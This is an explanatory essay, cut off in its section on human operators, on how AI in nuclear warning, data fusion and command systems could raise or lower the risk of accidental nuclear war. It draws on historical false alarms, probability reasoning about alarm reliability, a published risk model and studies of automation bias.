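# How AI-managed missile systems could cause an accidental nuclear war, and what changes when a rival is unstable

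## Nuclear command, accidental war and the parts AI now plays

Accidental nuclear war is nuclear war that no leader planned. It could begin with a false warning of attack or with a launch that nobody in authority ordered. It could also begin during a conventional war, when one side hits something that the other counts as part of its nuclear deterrent. The United States has run computers in its warning and defence systems since the late 1950s, and the Soviet Union soon did the same. Nuclear-armed states are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to missile warning, missile defence and the search for an enemy's launchers. AI today mostly means software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

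Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. Weapons must always fire when the leader orders it and never otherwise. These requirements conflict because a lock that prevents a rogue officer from launching also slows an authorized launch.

### From sensor to launch

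The American chain is the best documented. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) follows it through an imagined Russian first strike. Infrared satellites would probably detect the launch first, from the heat of the rocket engines. Ground radars then have to confirm it, because the United States wants two independent kinds of sensor to agree before it trusts a warning. A fault in one is unlikely to occur in the other at the same time. Meanwhile, officers and officials confer over secure lines. An early conference assesses the data, and if the evidence grows stronger, a missile attack conference confirms the details of the launch and reviews possible responses.

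Only the President can order a nuclear strike. A military aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase with the war plans and communications equipment, and the President proves his identity with codes printed on a card. Once he chooses an option, the command centre at the Pentagon turns it into a short encrypted message and sends it by several routes at once, including aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines. The crews check the message against sealed codes. Two people must act together, and electronic locks on most of the weapons open only with the right code. Bombers can turn back after take-off, but nobody can recall or disable a land-based missile once it has left its silo.

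Other states publish far less. In China, a launch order would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, according to a US-sponsored study cited in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026). India said in 2003 that only its Political Council, under the Prime Minister, can authorise nuclear use.

The time available for all this depends on where the missile comes from. Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack and "only minutes" for missiles from submarines or from within the region. Basic ballistics can roughly estimate these shorter times. On the path that needs the least energy, a missile covers a distance *R* in about √(2*R*/*g*) seconds, where *R* is in metres and *g*, the acceleration of gravity, is 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula ignores air drag, the curve of the Earth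 and the minute or so in which the engine burns, so it is only good for short ranges. A missile from a submarine 2,000 kilometres offshore would take between ten and eleven minutes to reach the coast. Islamabad and New Delhi are a little under 700 kilometres apart, so a missile between them would take about six.

The leader has only part of that time to decide. Suppose, for illustration, that detecting and assessing the attack takes five minutes, and sending the order and firing takes another five. Thirty minutes of warning then leaves twenty, and fifteen leaves five. A launch from the submarine leaves almost no time. Between India and Pakistan, the first warhead would land before an order could get through, so a government there must either be able to withstand the strike or have decided beforehand what happens if it cannot respond.

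### Why anyone would fire on a warning

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report incoming missiles but before any has exploded. One argument for it is that silos and many command posts are at fixed locations the enemy knows, so a leader who waits for proof may lose the missiles, the means of ordering their launch, or his own life. Another is that it deters attack, because an enemy who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to strike.

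The argument is weaker for a state with missile submarines at sea, which can survive a first strike and retaliate later. It is weaker still because the leader would be acting on sensor data about an explosion that has not yet happened. A false alarm can lead to a nuclear launch only if someone feels obliged to decide before impact. The United States deliberately keeps its own choice vague. According to Hays, US planning includes firing on confirmed warning, firing after the first detonations and riding out the whole attack, and outsiders cannot tell which has priority.

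Fear for the survival of their own weapons pushes other states the same way. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, reports that Russia's General Staff worries about its ability to retaliate as American capabilities improve. In a 2018 report that Saalman summarises, two scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote that AI can cause trouble without destroying a country's retaliatory force if it makes retaliation less credible, for instance by tracking mobile launchers. China still promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but its arms control white paper of November 2025 lists early warning and "rapid response" among the capabilities it is building. A state would need both to have the option of launching on warning.

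### The kinds of accidental war

A false alarm is a warning of an attack that is not taking place. In 1983, for example, a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that nobody had fired. An unauthorised launch is one that nobody with launch authority has ordered. None has ever happened, but McDonnell and colleagues describe a hypothetical case. A program that passes launch authority to the most senior survivor it can reach malfunctions, and it is connected to a second program that sends out launch orders automatically. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side crosses a line that it thinks harmless and the other thinks important (Johnson, 2021, *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*). For example, an air force might bomb a radar to protect its pilots without knowing that the radar also serves the enemy's nuclear warning system.

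Deliberate and inadvertent nuclear use overlap in practice. A president who fires because of a false alarm acts deliberately but on a false belief, and for this reason Johnson doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between the two. He also describes catalytic escalation, in which a third party sets two others against each other, for example through a cyber attack on one state's NC3 that appears to come from its main rival.

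McDonnell and colleagues instead distinguish failures of the technical and procedural safeguards on the weapons from leaders' decisions to use them. A leader may make that decision while mistaken about what is happening, or may reason that it is the least bad option, in which case the use is not accidental. The distinction is useful for thinking about AI because the remedies differ. Better locks and codes make an unauthorised launch less likely, but they do not help a leader who has been misinformed.

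They also assume that nuclear use is most likely to come out of a major conventional war. If so, inadvertent escalation deserves more attention, and equipment shared by nuclear and conventional forces makes it easier. Hays gives the example of the American AEHF communications satellites, which carry nuclear orders but spend most of their time on conventional military traffic. An enemy who attacked them to hamper a conventional campaign would also be attacking the President's link to his nuclear forces.

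### Where the person stands

Military writers describe human control by the person's place in a loop. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. With the human *out* of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene.

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Saalman points out that China's white paper a year later returned to a looser phrase, human control over "relevant weapon systems". She also notes a gap in US policy, which refers to human control for nuclear decisions but only to human judgement for conventional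 force, and some launchers and aircraft can carry either kind of weapon.

It is unclear what the promises require of an engineer. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI X Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025), which records a workshop on the subject, found no agreed account of what human control means in practice, and no known US guidance for judging proposals to put AI into NC3. The scope of the word "informing" is also unclear. If it covers every piece of software that shapes what a president hears, the promise may be impossible to keep, but if it covers only the last briefing, the promise allows a great deal of automation in the steps before it.

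### What is in service, planned or only under discussion

The evidence on this subject is thin. Saalman ranks the United States as the most open about AI in nuclear forces, with China "trailing a distant second", and she had to use technical journals, news and industry reports to fill gaps in official documents. Much of what McDonnell and colleagues report about Russia comes from research they did in the winter of 2021–22, so it describes intentions from before the full-scale war in Ukraine.

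Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear uses are for now "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Work on nuclear uses continues, and Scharre and Depp give cybersecurity for NC3 as an example, but the department is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This is only partly reassuring, because intelligence and planning software can shape a nuclear decision even if no one has classed it as nuclear.

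**Sensing.** American early-warning systems are already semi-automatic, and people interpret their output (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to filter out false missile tracks based on an object's speed, shape and altitude. No public source confirms that operators now use it for nuclear warning. Russia was developing AI for early warning when McDonnell and colleagues wrote. Saalman lists AI as already integrated into China's radars and early-warning platforms, though the secondary sources behind such entries rarely show how much the software does.

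The most concrete plans are for **data fusion**, the merging of many sensors' output into one picture. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, invited bids for a system to combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence on space and missile threats. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* notice allows at most five seconds between receiving data and displaying it, with two preferred. It calls for alerts with confidence scores that can serve an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or a fully automated process. The notice does not mention nuclear command, but a feed of missile threats is hard to keep from the people who warn of nuclear attack.

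Hays raises the unresolved question of how much weight software should give data from the newer networks of many cheaper satellites when combining it with other data. The current warning satellites have passed a strict certification for nuclear use, but most of the newer networks have not. The literature on Russia and China mainly describes faster data fusion as a likely aim.

**Battle management** means deciding which interceptor or weapon goes to which target. Northrop Grumman announced in July 2026 that it would work with the AI firm Camgian on air and missile defence, and Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports a similar partnership between BAE and Scale AI. Neither partnership is evidence of what has been deployed. The largest American project in this area is Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the US homeland. Russia was also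 developing AI for air and missile defence by 2023.

**Targeting** is the best-documented use of AI in service, although the record comes from conventional war. US forces used AI to analyse intelligence and pick out possible targets in the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Agahi. It is much harder to establish whether anyone has used the same tools against nuclear launchers. McDonnell and colleagues say the United States probably aims to track mobile targets with AI, and The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues from contracts and commanders' statements that such tracking is under way. Saalman reports AI-assisted precision guidance in China's DF-26, a missile that can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and in its hypersonic gliders. Russia has mainly been interested in using AI to guide the unusual new weapons that President Putin announced in 2018.

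**Advice to leaders** has moved from discussion to early use, at least among staff officers. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has since described staff using it to plan routes and manage assets, in an interview with the trade outlet DefenseScoop, cited here from Formosa Deportiva's Spanish reprint, *Comandos de combate generando planes de guerra más rápido y antes*. These are logistics tasks, well short of advising a president. No public source shows an AI system briefing a Russian or Chinese leader on nuclear options.

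States are most cautious in public about using AI in **launch** decisions. The US defence authorisation act for 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a presidential order. Russian military writers insist on a human in the loop, although questions remain about Perimeter, a partly automated retaliation system inherited from the Soviet Union. There is no public evidence that any state lets modern AI decide on a launch.

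Shanahan (2025), a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that he saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. This is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony six months earlier about bringing machine learning into "the nuclear systems architecture", or with the cybersecurity work that Scharre and Depp mention. The claim holds up if it refers only to the decision to launch.

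Shanahan thinks indirect integration of AI is "all but certain", through intelligence systems, conventional weapons and office tools whose output reaches nuclear decision-makers. The US Air Force alone owns more than a hundred separate NC3 systems, and many more networks feed into them. A president might never learn that a language model had drafted part of the assessment he was reading. On present evidence, AI is more likely to affect a nuclear decision in this way than by launching weapons itself.

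### What "unstable leadership" means

The risk from any of these systems also depends on the rival. Here, *unstable leadership* means any of three separate conditions. A leader may be erratic or unusually willing to run risks. A regime may fear that enemies at home or abroad are about to overthrow it or kill its leaders. Or a central government may be losing control of its weapons, so that the people who hold them no longer reliably follow its orders.

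The label "unstable" is disputed for good reasons. Governments usually apply it to their enemies and seldom to themselves. Some leaders act unpredictably on purpose, because a rival who thinks them reckless may give way. A ruler who fears assassination may be judging the danger correctly, since the American and Israeli strikes of 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader and much of its security cabinet. The term therefore describes a government's situation, not anyone's mental state, and any nuclear-armed state could come to fit it, including one that had looked steady for decades.

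## False alarms in missile warning

A missile warning system can miss an attack, or it can report one that is not happening. Designers fear a missed attack more, because it could destroy the forces that depend on the warning, so they set the sensors to report anything doubtful and leave people to judge whether it is real. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can produce infrared signals much like those a satellite detects from a rocket engine.

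False alarms are routine. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, an inquiry by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), reports 3,703 routine conferences between American command posts in the eighteen months to the end of June 1980, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Officers escalated four times to a threat assessment conference, which brings in people as senior as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The causes were an old rocket body falling out of orbit, a training exercise, a Soviet training launch with an unusual predicted path, and a broken computer chip. Nobody had ever called a missile attack conference, the level that brings in the President.

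### Five alarms

On 5 October 1960, an American warning radar that had entered service five days earlier at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the Moon, and the system classed them as a possible missile threat. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, while one from a missile 3,000 miles away takes about a thirtieth of a second. A radar that sends pulses in quick succession can therefore match the Moon's echo to a later pulse and calculate that the object is much closer than it is.

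In a much-repeated version of the story, which appears in Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015), the radar reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a classified history that Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues wrote for the Pentagon in 1975, gives a less alarming account. It says that the system predicted no impact points and that both commands that received the alarm treated it as false. These were NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses warning data, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Engineers later improved the filtering to exclude radar echoes from the Moon.

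**The training tape, 1979.** On 9 November 1979, a technician put a tape that simulated a large Soviet attack into a NORAD computer, and the simulated missiles appeared on live screens at several command posts. *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* (Wright, 2016) calls it inexplicable that the data were sent there. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the plane from which a president would command a war took off without him. Officers dismissed the alarm after six minutes because satellite data did not confirm it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Radar sites had not detected any missiles either. Some officers doubted the warning from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

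**The faulty chip, 1980.** NORAD used to test its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages formatted like a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a faulty 47-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. At about 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. A few minutes later the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles.

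In June 1980, officers at every command post decided within minutes that the warning data were wrong, because the satellites and radars showed no missiles and the reported missile counts followed no sensible pattern and differed between posts. Ending the alert took much longer. According to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, 32 minutes passed between the first false reading and the end of the last conference. In that time, the Pentagon's duty officer escalated the alert to a threat assessment conference, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. The false missile readings returned, and Strategic Air Command (SAC) sent its crews to their aircraft a second time.

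Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system had worked, because people judged the data correctly and the country was never close to war. The 2023 reconstruction is more critical. Officers who could see from the sensors that no attack was under way still gave weight to a screen of random numbers, because the checklists they had to follow had no entry for a malfunctioning machine. The senators seem right that the country was not close to a launch, but the timeline supports the criticism of the procedures.

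On 26 September 1983, at a time of very high tension between the superpowers, Soviet satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Russia Matters traces the error to the satellite Cosmos 1382, which had picked up sunlight reflected from cloud tops. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite control centre near Moscow, reported a false alarm. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that the United States would have started a nuclear war with a barrage rather than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system. Ground radars, which should have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing.

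Specialists on the Soviet forces dispute the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. In 1983 the Soviet Union still planned to absorb an attack and strike back with whatever survived, and it was only starting to build the means to fire while warheads were landing. The satellite alarm also went automatically to at least three higher levels of command, any of which might have recognised the mistake. With only a warning, the General Staff could at most have issued a preliminary command that made the forces ready to retaliate, and it would have launched nothing until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil. This account of Soviet plans is persuasive, but nobody can know what frightened leaders would have done if Petrov had reported the alarm as genuine.

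**The Norwegian rocket, 1995.** On 25 January 1995 Russian radar detected a Norwegian rocket carrying scientific instruments. It looked as if it might be a Trident missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, knew of no other case in which a warning led an American or Russian leader to explicitly consider an immediate nuclear response. Russia's leaders decided against one. The radar had worked properly, so a check for faulty equipment would have found nothing wrong.

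### How likely an alarm is to be real

Petrov and the American officers were all setting an alarm against their belief that an attack was unlikely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much that belief matters. Let *p* be the probability of an attack before the alarm sounds. Let *h* be the hit rate, the chance that an attack sets off the alarm, and let *f* be the false alarm rate, the chance that the alarm sounds when there is no attack. Then:

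probability that the alarm is real = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The numerator is the chance of an attack that sets off the alarm. The denominator adds the chance of an alarm without an attack.

Suppose that *h* is 0.99 and that *f* is 1 in 10,000 in any given hour, or slightly less than one false alarm a year. If the chance of an attack in that hour is one in a million in calm times, only about 1% of alarms would be real, even with a sensor this accurate, because attacks are so much rarer than false alarms.

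If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000 per hour, the same alarm from the same equipment is real about 91% of the time. That rate is very pessimistic. Over the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis, it would mean about one chance in four of an attack. But a frightened government might believe it, and the formula uses what the government believes. Nobody can measure *p*, because it is a guess about an opponent's intentions. A rival who seems erratic or cornered pushes the guess up, and if it is too high, a false alarm looks convincing.

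American procedures contained a rough version of this calculation. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two justified a high-confidence assessment of an attack. In a crisis the intelligence would already be positive, so one faulty sensor could be enough. Because NORAD also worried about sabotage, it would have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor in a crisis as a sign of attack. These rules make sense for a commander who fears a surprise attack, but they remove a safeguard when leaders are readiest to believe an alarm.

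Outside a crisis, NORAD wanted an alarm from both a satellite and a radar. If their false alarms are independent, the chance that both raise one in the same hour is *f* times *f*, or one in 100 million. With the calm-time figure for *p*, an alarm from both is real about 99% of the time, compared with 1% for either alone.

A silent sensor is also evidence. If a radar with a 99% hit rate shows nothing once missiles should have come into view, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of about 100. In the crisis example, a silent radar lowers the probability from 91% to 9%. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) applies similar reasoning to Pearl Harbor, where the Japanese fleet's radio silence was highly informative but analysts misread it. In the paper's model, an analyst revises the probabilities after each new signal, then either raises the alarm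 or waits, which brings more evidence but leaves less time to respond.

Waiting for radar to check a satellite alarm uses up much of the warning time. Wainstein and colleagues give about 27 minutes of warning from satellites for an intercontinental missile coming over the pole, and about 15 from the ground radars of the time, so the radar check came about twelve minutes after the satellite alarm. For a missile from a nearby submarine, there may be no time to wait. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a false alarm about a submarine launch off Oregon. William Odom, an aide to President Carter's national security adviser, took the early-morning call and was left wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

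### When one model reads both sensors

The jump from 1% to 99% requires the satellite's and radar's errors to be independent. If some causes produce false alarms from both at once, the result depends on how often the radar also gives a false alarm when the satellite does. The table keeps the other numbers from the calm-time example.

| When the satellite alarm is false, how often the radar alarm is false too | Probability that an alarm from both is real |
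|---|---|
| 1 time in 10,000 (independent errors) | 99% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 time in 100 | 49% |
| 1 time in 10 | 9% |
| Every time | 1% |

If just one in a hundred satellite false alarms also causes a false alarm on the radar, a warning from both systems is no more likely to be real than false, and if all of them do, the radar's confirmation adds no evidence of an attack.

Data fusion can link the errors of otherwise separate sensors. A satellite and a radar share no parts, and the satellite detects heat while the radar detects solid objects. But if one model processes both feeds, a flaw in its code or training data can affect both results. A less noticeable link can form after a satellite alarm. The model may then give more weight to a faint radar return that it would otherwise discard as noise. The operator sees two sensors in agreement, although the radar result depends partly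 on the satellite.

The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were faults of this type. Bad data entered after the sensors, in equipment that served several command posts, and spread to them. In 1980 NORAD had no display of what it was sending to the others, and engineers added one only afterwards. But SAC and the Pentagon also received data directly from the satellites and from the radars that detect submarine-launched missiles, so their officers could compare NORAD's numbers with data that had not passed through the faulty chip. If a fused picture replaced these direct feeds, officers would lose that comparison.

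Engineers cannot determine by testing how strongly two sensors' errors are linked. To show with 95% confidence that one sensor's false alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000 per hour, they need about 30,000 hours without a false alarm, or nearly three and a half years. To show with the same confidence that the chance of both sensors giving a false alarm in the same hour is below 1 in 100 million, they would need about 34,000 years without a joint false alarm. They have to argue from the design that joint false alarms are this rare, which is fairly easy if the two sensors share nothing but much harder if one neural network reads both.

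### What machine learning changes

A machine-learning model depends on the examples it learns from, and the most important examples for missile warning do not exist because nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack.

Engineers can use test launches to estimate how often a warning system detects real missiles. In 1966 and 1967, an American radio system that detected missiles passing through the upper atmosphere picked up 198 of 210 Soviet test launches. But tests mostly involve one missile, or a few, from known sites. The detection rate may be different in an attack, which might involve hundreds of missiles at once, along with decoys, jamming and strikes on the sensors.

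With no real nuclear attacks to learn from, engineers have to train the model on simulated ones, which reflect assumptions about how the enemy would behave. Petrov doubted the alarm in 1983 partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. If every simulated first strike involves hundreds of missiles, the model may dismiss a small attack that is real. If engineers add small attacks to correct for this, the model becomes more likely to mistake five flashes of sunlight on cloud for missiles. They have no real attacks to help them balance these two risks. The 1979 tape also showed that a simulated attack can look real on the screen, so a warning network has to keep the simulations it uses for training and testing strictly separate from live data.

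Both rule-based and learned software can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) note in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that rule-based systems often perform badly in situations their rules do not cover, and that learning systems can pick up behaviour their designers never intended. A model that can only classify signals as missiles or non-missiles will classify the Moon as one or the other, so it needs another way to recognise signals unlike anything in its training data. The false alarms of 1960 and 1983 had causes that the existing filters did not catch, and engineers fixed the filters afterwards. Engineers can correct a learned model in the same way, but only after it has made the mistake once.

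Many models also attach a confidence score to each answer, and an officer may mistake the score for the probability of an attack. The two can be very different, because attacks can be common in the training data but are extremely rare in the world. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events gives a new signal a score of 99%. Even if the score is perfectly accurate for that mixture, it means only that an attack is 99 times as likely as a harmless event to produce the signal. If the chance of an attack was one in a million beforehand, it is now about one in 10,000. Engineers can correct the score, but only by choosing a value for *p*, the chance of an attack before the signal arrives, which builds a political judgement about the enemy into the software.

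An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. Horowitz and colleagues describe inputs designed to make a neural network confidently misidentify false data, and "data poisoning", in which someone tampers with the training examples so that the model learns the wrong thing. Adding deceptive examples to the training data helps somewhat, but Horowitz and colleagues knew of no full solution in 2019. A third country might want to create a false alarm, while an attacker would more likely want to hide a real launch or make the crews stop trusting their screens. Hart and Goldwater raised this last possibility in 1980, when they asked whether controllers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of erroneous data.

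### The case for better fusion

AI could also make false alarms rarer. Agahi describes software that would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with earlier ones, and software that would look for odd patterns in sensor readings to identify failing instruments. Horowitz and colleagues add that automation, if used well, could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time in a crisis.

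Past false alarms partly support the idea that better software would help. Software that looked for odd patterns would surely have flagged the 1980 data, in which the number of missiles changed at random and differed between command posts. A model trained on enough examples of sunlight on clouds might have rejected the 1983 signal. If better software cut the false alarm rate in the worked example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 without missing more real attacks, an alarm in calm times would be real about 9% of the time instead of 1%, and there would be only one false alarm about every eleven years.

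The other alarms are less encouraging. The missiles on the 1979 tape were meant to look realistic, so comparing them with known signatures might well have confirmed them as real. The 1995 alarm came from the actual launch of a Norwegian rocket. Agahi points out that detecting a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a threat, which depends on political and military context that the software may lack. In 1995 the most useful context was an announcement of the launch, which had not reached the right people.

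Simple fixes also solved much of the 1980 problem. They didn't need AI, and an officer could understand all of them. NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and added an automatic check that each message arrived as sent. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds, in most circumstances, before alerting the bombers.

The Pentagon's September 2026 request for data-fusion software sets a five-second limit for displaying new data and asks for alerts with confidence scores. Military Times quotes a further aim of finding patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". The accuracy requirement is less precise than the delay limit. Bidders have to show "significant" improvement over existing systems, and the published account of the request mentions no maximum false alarm rate.

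A five-second limit makes sense for missile defence, where interceptors have to launch quickly. It helps much less with nuclear warning, where the longest delay is the wait for missiles to come within sight of a radar, which faster software cannot shorten. Quick fusion does give a leader more time if it replaces minutes of phone calls between command posts and he spends those minutes waiting for the radar. If officers instead treat the fused alert as confirmation and brief him sooner, he may have to decide on weaker evidence than before.

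Confidence scores could help if engineers test them against real events and adjust them for how rare attacks are. Relying on patterns that no analyst could find is harder to justify in missile warning, because no analyst could check them either. In 1980, SAC could telephone NORAD and ask whether its sensors showed anything. The 2023 reconstruction raises the question of what such a call would achieve if an AI system that NORAD did not understand had produced the warning on the screen. Whether an officer would overrule the system depends partly on automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

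In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues thought cautious government departments were unlikely to lead in using machine learning for nuclear operations. The request is not for a nuclear system, so it does not refute them, but it shows that the Pentagon is looking for machine-learning software for a task very close to nuclear warning.

### Estimates of the yearly risk

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler tried to estimate how likely the United States or Russia is to launch nuclear missiles in response to a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. For each kind of false alarm, the model multiplies how often it occurs in a year by the chance that officers report it to the national leader and the chance that the leader then orders a launch. It does this separately for calm periods and crises, then adds the results.

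The median estimate was 0.9% a year. The average was higher, at 2%, because a few combinations of assumptions gave very high risks. The middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%. If the risk stayed constant for fifty years, the chance of at least one such launch would be about 36% at the median, 1% at the low end of the range, and 97% at the high end. Because the range is so wide, the estimate is more useful for comparing dangers than for judging how safe the world is.

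The spread comes from the model's inputs. The alarm rates are from American records for 1977 to 1983, the only years with public figures. Each of those years had between 43 and 255 low-level conferences and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. The model assumes that Russian systems behave like American ones, and that a crisis between the two countries most likely occurs about once every fifty years and lasts between 13 and 30 days. In calm times an alarm needs support from two kinds of sensor before it can reach the leader, but in a crisis one unresolved alarm can be enough.

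The weakest input is the chance that a leader would fire in response to a false alarm. No leader ever has, and the three researchers knew of only one alarm that had reached a leader, the Norwegian rocket. They used a standard method for events that have not yet happened, which starts by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely and then adjusts for the record. With one alarm and no launch, the method gives an average chance of one in three that a leader fires the next time an alarm reaches them. Few people would find that plausible for a calm day, which shows how little can be concluded from a single case.

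A second version of the model assumes that no leader would believe an alarm outside a crisis. The median then falls to 0.3% a year, with a range of 0.001% to 5%. About half of the average risk in the main estimate comes from alarms outside a crisis. More decision time lowers the risk a great deal in both versions. In the main version, the median falls from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries credibly keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts.

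There are few ways to check such figures. The three could count 37 years without an accidental war, which casts doubt on any average above about 8% a year but is consistent with any lower one. The engineer Martin Hellman had earlier estimated the chance that deterrence fails from any cause at around 1% a year. His estimate is similar in size but covers more kinds of war, so it is weak confirmation at best. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman sees serious difficulties in adapting these methods from nuclear power and spaceflight. RAND found that the United States did not appear to have any consistently used method for assessing the risk.

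The model is also a poor guide to the effect of AI. In it, halving the number of false alarms does not halve the risk. Fewer past alarms mean fewer recorded cases of officers showing restraint, so the method estimates that they are more likely to pass the next alarm to the leader. This is mostly a product of the statistics, although crews who rarely see a false alarm might in fact trust their screens more. More seriously, the model treats false alarms as independent events that occur at random and at a steady rate. It does not account for software that makes the same mistake on every screen at once, or that makes more mistakes in a crisis because the signals then look least like its training data.

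## Human operators who check an AI's advice

A false alarm becomes dangerous when people believe it. Petrov did not believe the one he received in 1983, and American officers rejected theirs in 1980 after comparing their screens with the sensors. Governments that promise human control over nuclear weapons are relying on officers to judge an AI system's warnings just as well. Researchers have studied for decades how pilots and doctors respond to a machine's advice. Two recent experiments used a military task instead, and one tested future army officers.

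### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias takes two forms. An officer makes an error of commission when he acts on wrong advice, for example by reporting an attack because the software shows one, even though the radar shows nothing. He makes an error of omission when he misses an attack or a broken sensor because the software raised no alert.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when good evidence shows it is more reliable than one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

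Even an unbiased officer may have good reason to report an alarm that is probably false, because missing a real attack could do far more harm. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *M* the harm of failing to report a real attack and *F* the harm of reporting a false one. He should report the alarm if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If he thinks a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a needless report, the threshold is 1%. A single alarm in the calm-time example was about that likely to be real, so he can reasonably report almost every alarm. This is safe only if someone above him applies a much stricter standard, because for the person who orders a launch, *F* is the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

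Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which would put some pressure on operators to wait. But that leniency probably doesn't protect an officer whose whole job is to give warning.

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found more reliance when time was short and another that found less. In its own experiment, 28 pathology specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. About 7% of the time, they gave up a correct estimate because of wrong advice. A time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, because the specialists gave the AI's estimate more weight.

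Experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A warning system that has worked well for months would build the same trust unintentionally. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with a tool that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

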